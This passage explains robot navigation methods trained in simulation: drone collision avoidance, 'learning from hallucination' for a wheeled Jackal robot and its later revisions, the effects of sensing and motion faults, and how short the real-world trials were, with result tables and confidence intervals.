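Zhang and colleagues also trained drones to avoid each other, using a simulator that represented every drone as a sphere. In a real test, two groups of three drones started on opposite sides of a gate too narrow for all six at once. The drones swapped sides without communicating, and some waited or backed up to let others through.

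Drones are well suited to this kind of training. A drone never has to touch anything to fly through a forest, so it can succeed even though the simulator leaves out physical contact. A four-legged robot crawling through a gap barely taller than its body is much more likely to brush against something.

### Obstacles added after the drive

The next method, *learning from hallucination*, uses no penalty. The robot moves through open space, and a program afterwards works out where obstacles could have been. *Toward Agile Maneuvers in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for the wheeled Clearpath Jackal.

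The method works as follows:

1. A simulated Jackal drives around an empty space for less than four minutes, while a person pushes a joystick at random.
2. For each short movement, a program fills the whole surrounding area with imaginary obstacles, except for the space that the robot's body passed through.
3. The program computes what the robot's laser scanner would have measured among those obstacles.
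4. A network learns to output the robot's original movement when it receives that scan and a nearby goal.

A random movement is rarely a good way to reach a goal, but if obstacles fill all the space around its path, it becomes the only way through and therefore the best one. Every movement then becomes a correct example of driving through a very narrow passage. The network learns by copying these recorded actions, which is called imitation learning, so there is no reward to maximize and no penalty weight to choose.

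The method also avoids the problem of missing contact forces, which a penalty can't do. A robot trained with penetrable obstacles spends part of its training inside them, where the simulated motion is wrong. Here the program places obstacles only where the robot didn't go, so the recorded movements would have been the same if the obstacles had been solid. But the training data contain no mistakes, so the network can't learn how to recover from one.

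Xiao and colleagues therefore added other safeguards on the real robot. A conventional planner finds a rough path around the real obstacles. A collision checker then simulates slightly varied versions of the network's command. It slows the robot if some of these versions would cause a collision, and makes it back away if the original command would.

They built a course whose narrowest passages were only about 1.3 times the size of the robot, and ran four systems ten times each.

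| System | Clean runs | Runs with a collision | Failed to finish | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from hallucination | 9 | 1 | 0 | 45.8 s |
| Conventional planner with settings learned from a human driver | 8 | 2 | 0 | 74.1 s |
| Network that copied a human driver on the same course | 2 | 5 | 3 | 53.9 s |
| Conventional planner with default settings | 0 | 0 | 10 | – |

The one collision in the top row was gentle. The robot had never encountered a real obstacle in training, or even a simulated one.

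The safeguards can't fully explain this result, because the network that copied a human driver had the same recovery routine and safety check but only two clean runs. If the two networks were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large in favour of learning from hallucination about once in 365 times. The safety check missed some of the collisions because the obstacles were too close for the laser scanner to measure. The difference of one clean run between learning from hallucination and the tuned conventional planner is too small to be meaningful, though the robot was much faster with learning from hallucination.

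The original method trains the network only on scans of very tight passages, so the program has to add imaginary walls to the real scan while the robot is driving. This requires a detailed path in advance and makes the robot cautious even in open space. Xiao, Liu and Stone (2020), in *Agile Robot Navigation through Hallucinated Learning and Sober Deployment*, remove this requirement by imagining fewer obstacles during training. They start with the smallest set that would make the recorded movement the shortest route. For example, if the robot turned a corner, there must be an obstacle at the corner, because otherwise cutting across would have been shorter. They then add other obstacles at random, and the trained robot can use its real scan unchanged.

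*From Agile Ground to Aerial Navigation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to place the obstacles. The network proposes a layout, a planner finds the best path through it, and training adjusts the layout until that path matches the recorded movement. On a real course, over five runs each, the Jackal took an average of 41.1 seconds with this method, 50.6 with the 2020 revision and 78.4 with the original. The paper reports only times for the real course, so these results don't show whether the faster versions were also safer. All the drone measurements come from simulation.

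In *Dyna-LfLH*, Abdul Ghani, Wang and colleagues (2024) extend the method to obstacles that move in straight lines at constant speed. They tested it in simulation and on a real Jackal, and report a success rate up to 25% better than the methods they compared it with.

### Faults in sensing and faults in motion

When one of these robots hits something, the cause may have little to do with training with penetrable obstacles. Zhang and colleagues flew another version of their drone on the course with boxes and trees. This version got its speed estimate from a camera-based tracking system, which tends to drift during fast flight. It succeeded less often, particularly at higher speeds, and crashed into trees on some flights. The drone didn't crash when a laboratory motion-capture system supplied the speed, so the problem was the speed estimate rather than how the drone had learned to treat obstacles.

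Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026), in *NavRL++*, measure the effects of sensing and motion faults separately. They don't compare penetrable obstacles with solid ones. They took a navigation policy trained in a simulator without faults, then introduced one fault at a time among moving obstacles:

- They made the robot miss 30% of the moving obstacles it should have detected. This lowered its success rate by more than 5 percentage points.
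- They added noise to its measurements, delayed its observations by up to 0.1 seconds or its actions by up to 0.04 seconds, or made its speed control up to 40% stronger or weaker. Each of these lowered the success rate by about 1 to 3 points.

All the faults together lowered it by more than 10 points, and by more than 15 in the most crowded setting. Missed detections lowered it the most, but the ranking depends on how severe Xu and colleagues made each fault. A robot whose motors differed more from the simulated ones might have more trouble with motion than with sensing.

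Training with the faults helped only when the policy had some memory. Further training with them raised the overall success rate from 90.5% to 94.1% for a policy that received the last two seconds of observations, but lowered it from 92.9% to 77.3% for one that received only the current observation. This may be because a policy with memory can still take account of an obstacle that its sensors have briefly missed.

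All these figures come from simulation. Xu and colleagues also ran the system on a real drone and a real four-legged robot, but they give no trial counts, and a separate program corrected commands that it predicted would cause a collision.

### How long the robots were tested

The trials with clear counts are all short. The intervals below are 95% confidence intervals for the rate of clean runs, assuming independent trials.

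| Trial | Obstacles in training | Protection besides the learned policy | Clean runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, ground obstacles | Penetrable for the teacher | None described | 5 of 5 | 48–100% |
| Fan and colleagues, overhanging obstacles | Penetrable for the teacher | None described | 4 of 5 | 28–99% |
| Zhang and colleagues, drone without speed measurement | Penetrable | None described | 30 of 30 | 88–100% |
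| Xiao and colleagues, narrow course | Imaginary, added afterwards | Path planner and collision checker | 9 of 10 | 55–100% |

The ten runs by Xiao and colleagues total less than eight minutes of driving, with one collision. At that rate, a robot working an eight-hour shift on an equally narrow course would collide about 60 times. The rate would be lower in most workplaces because they have more room, but a few minutes of driving is too little to estimate how much lower.
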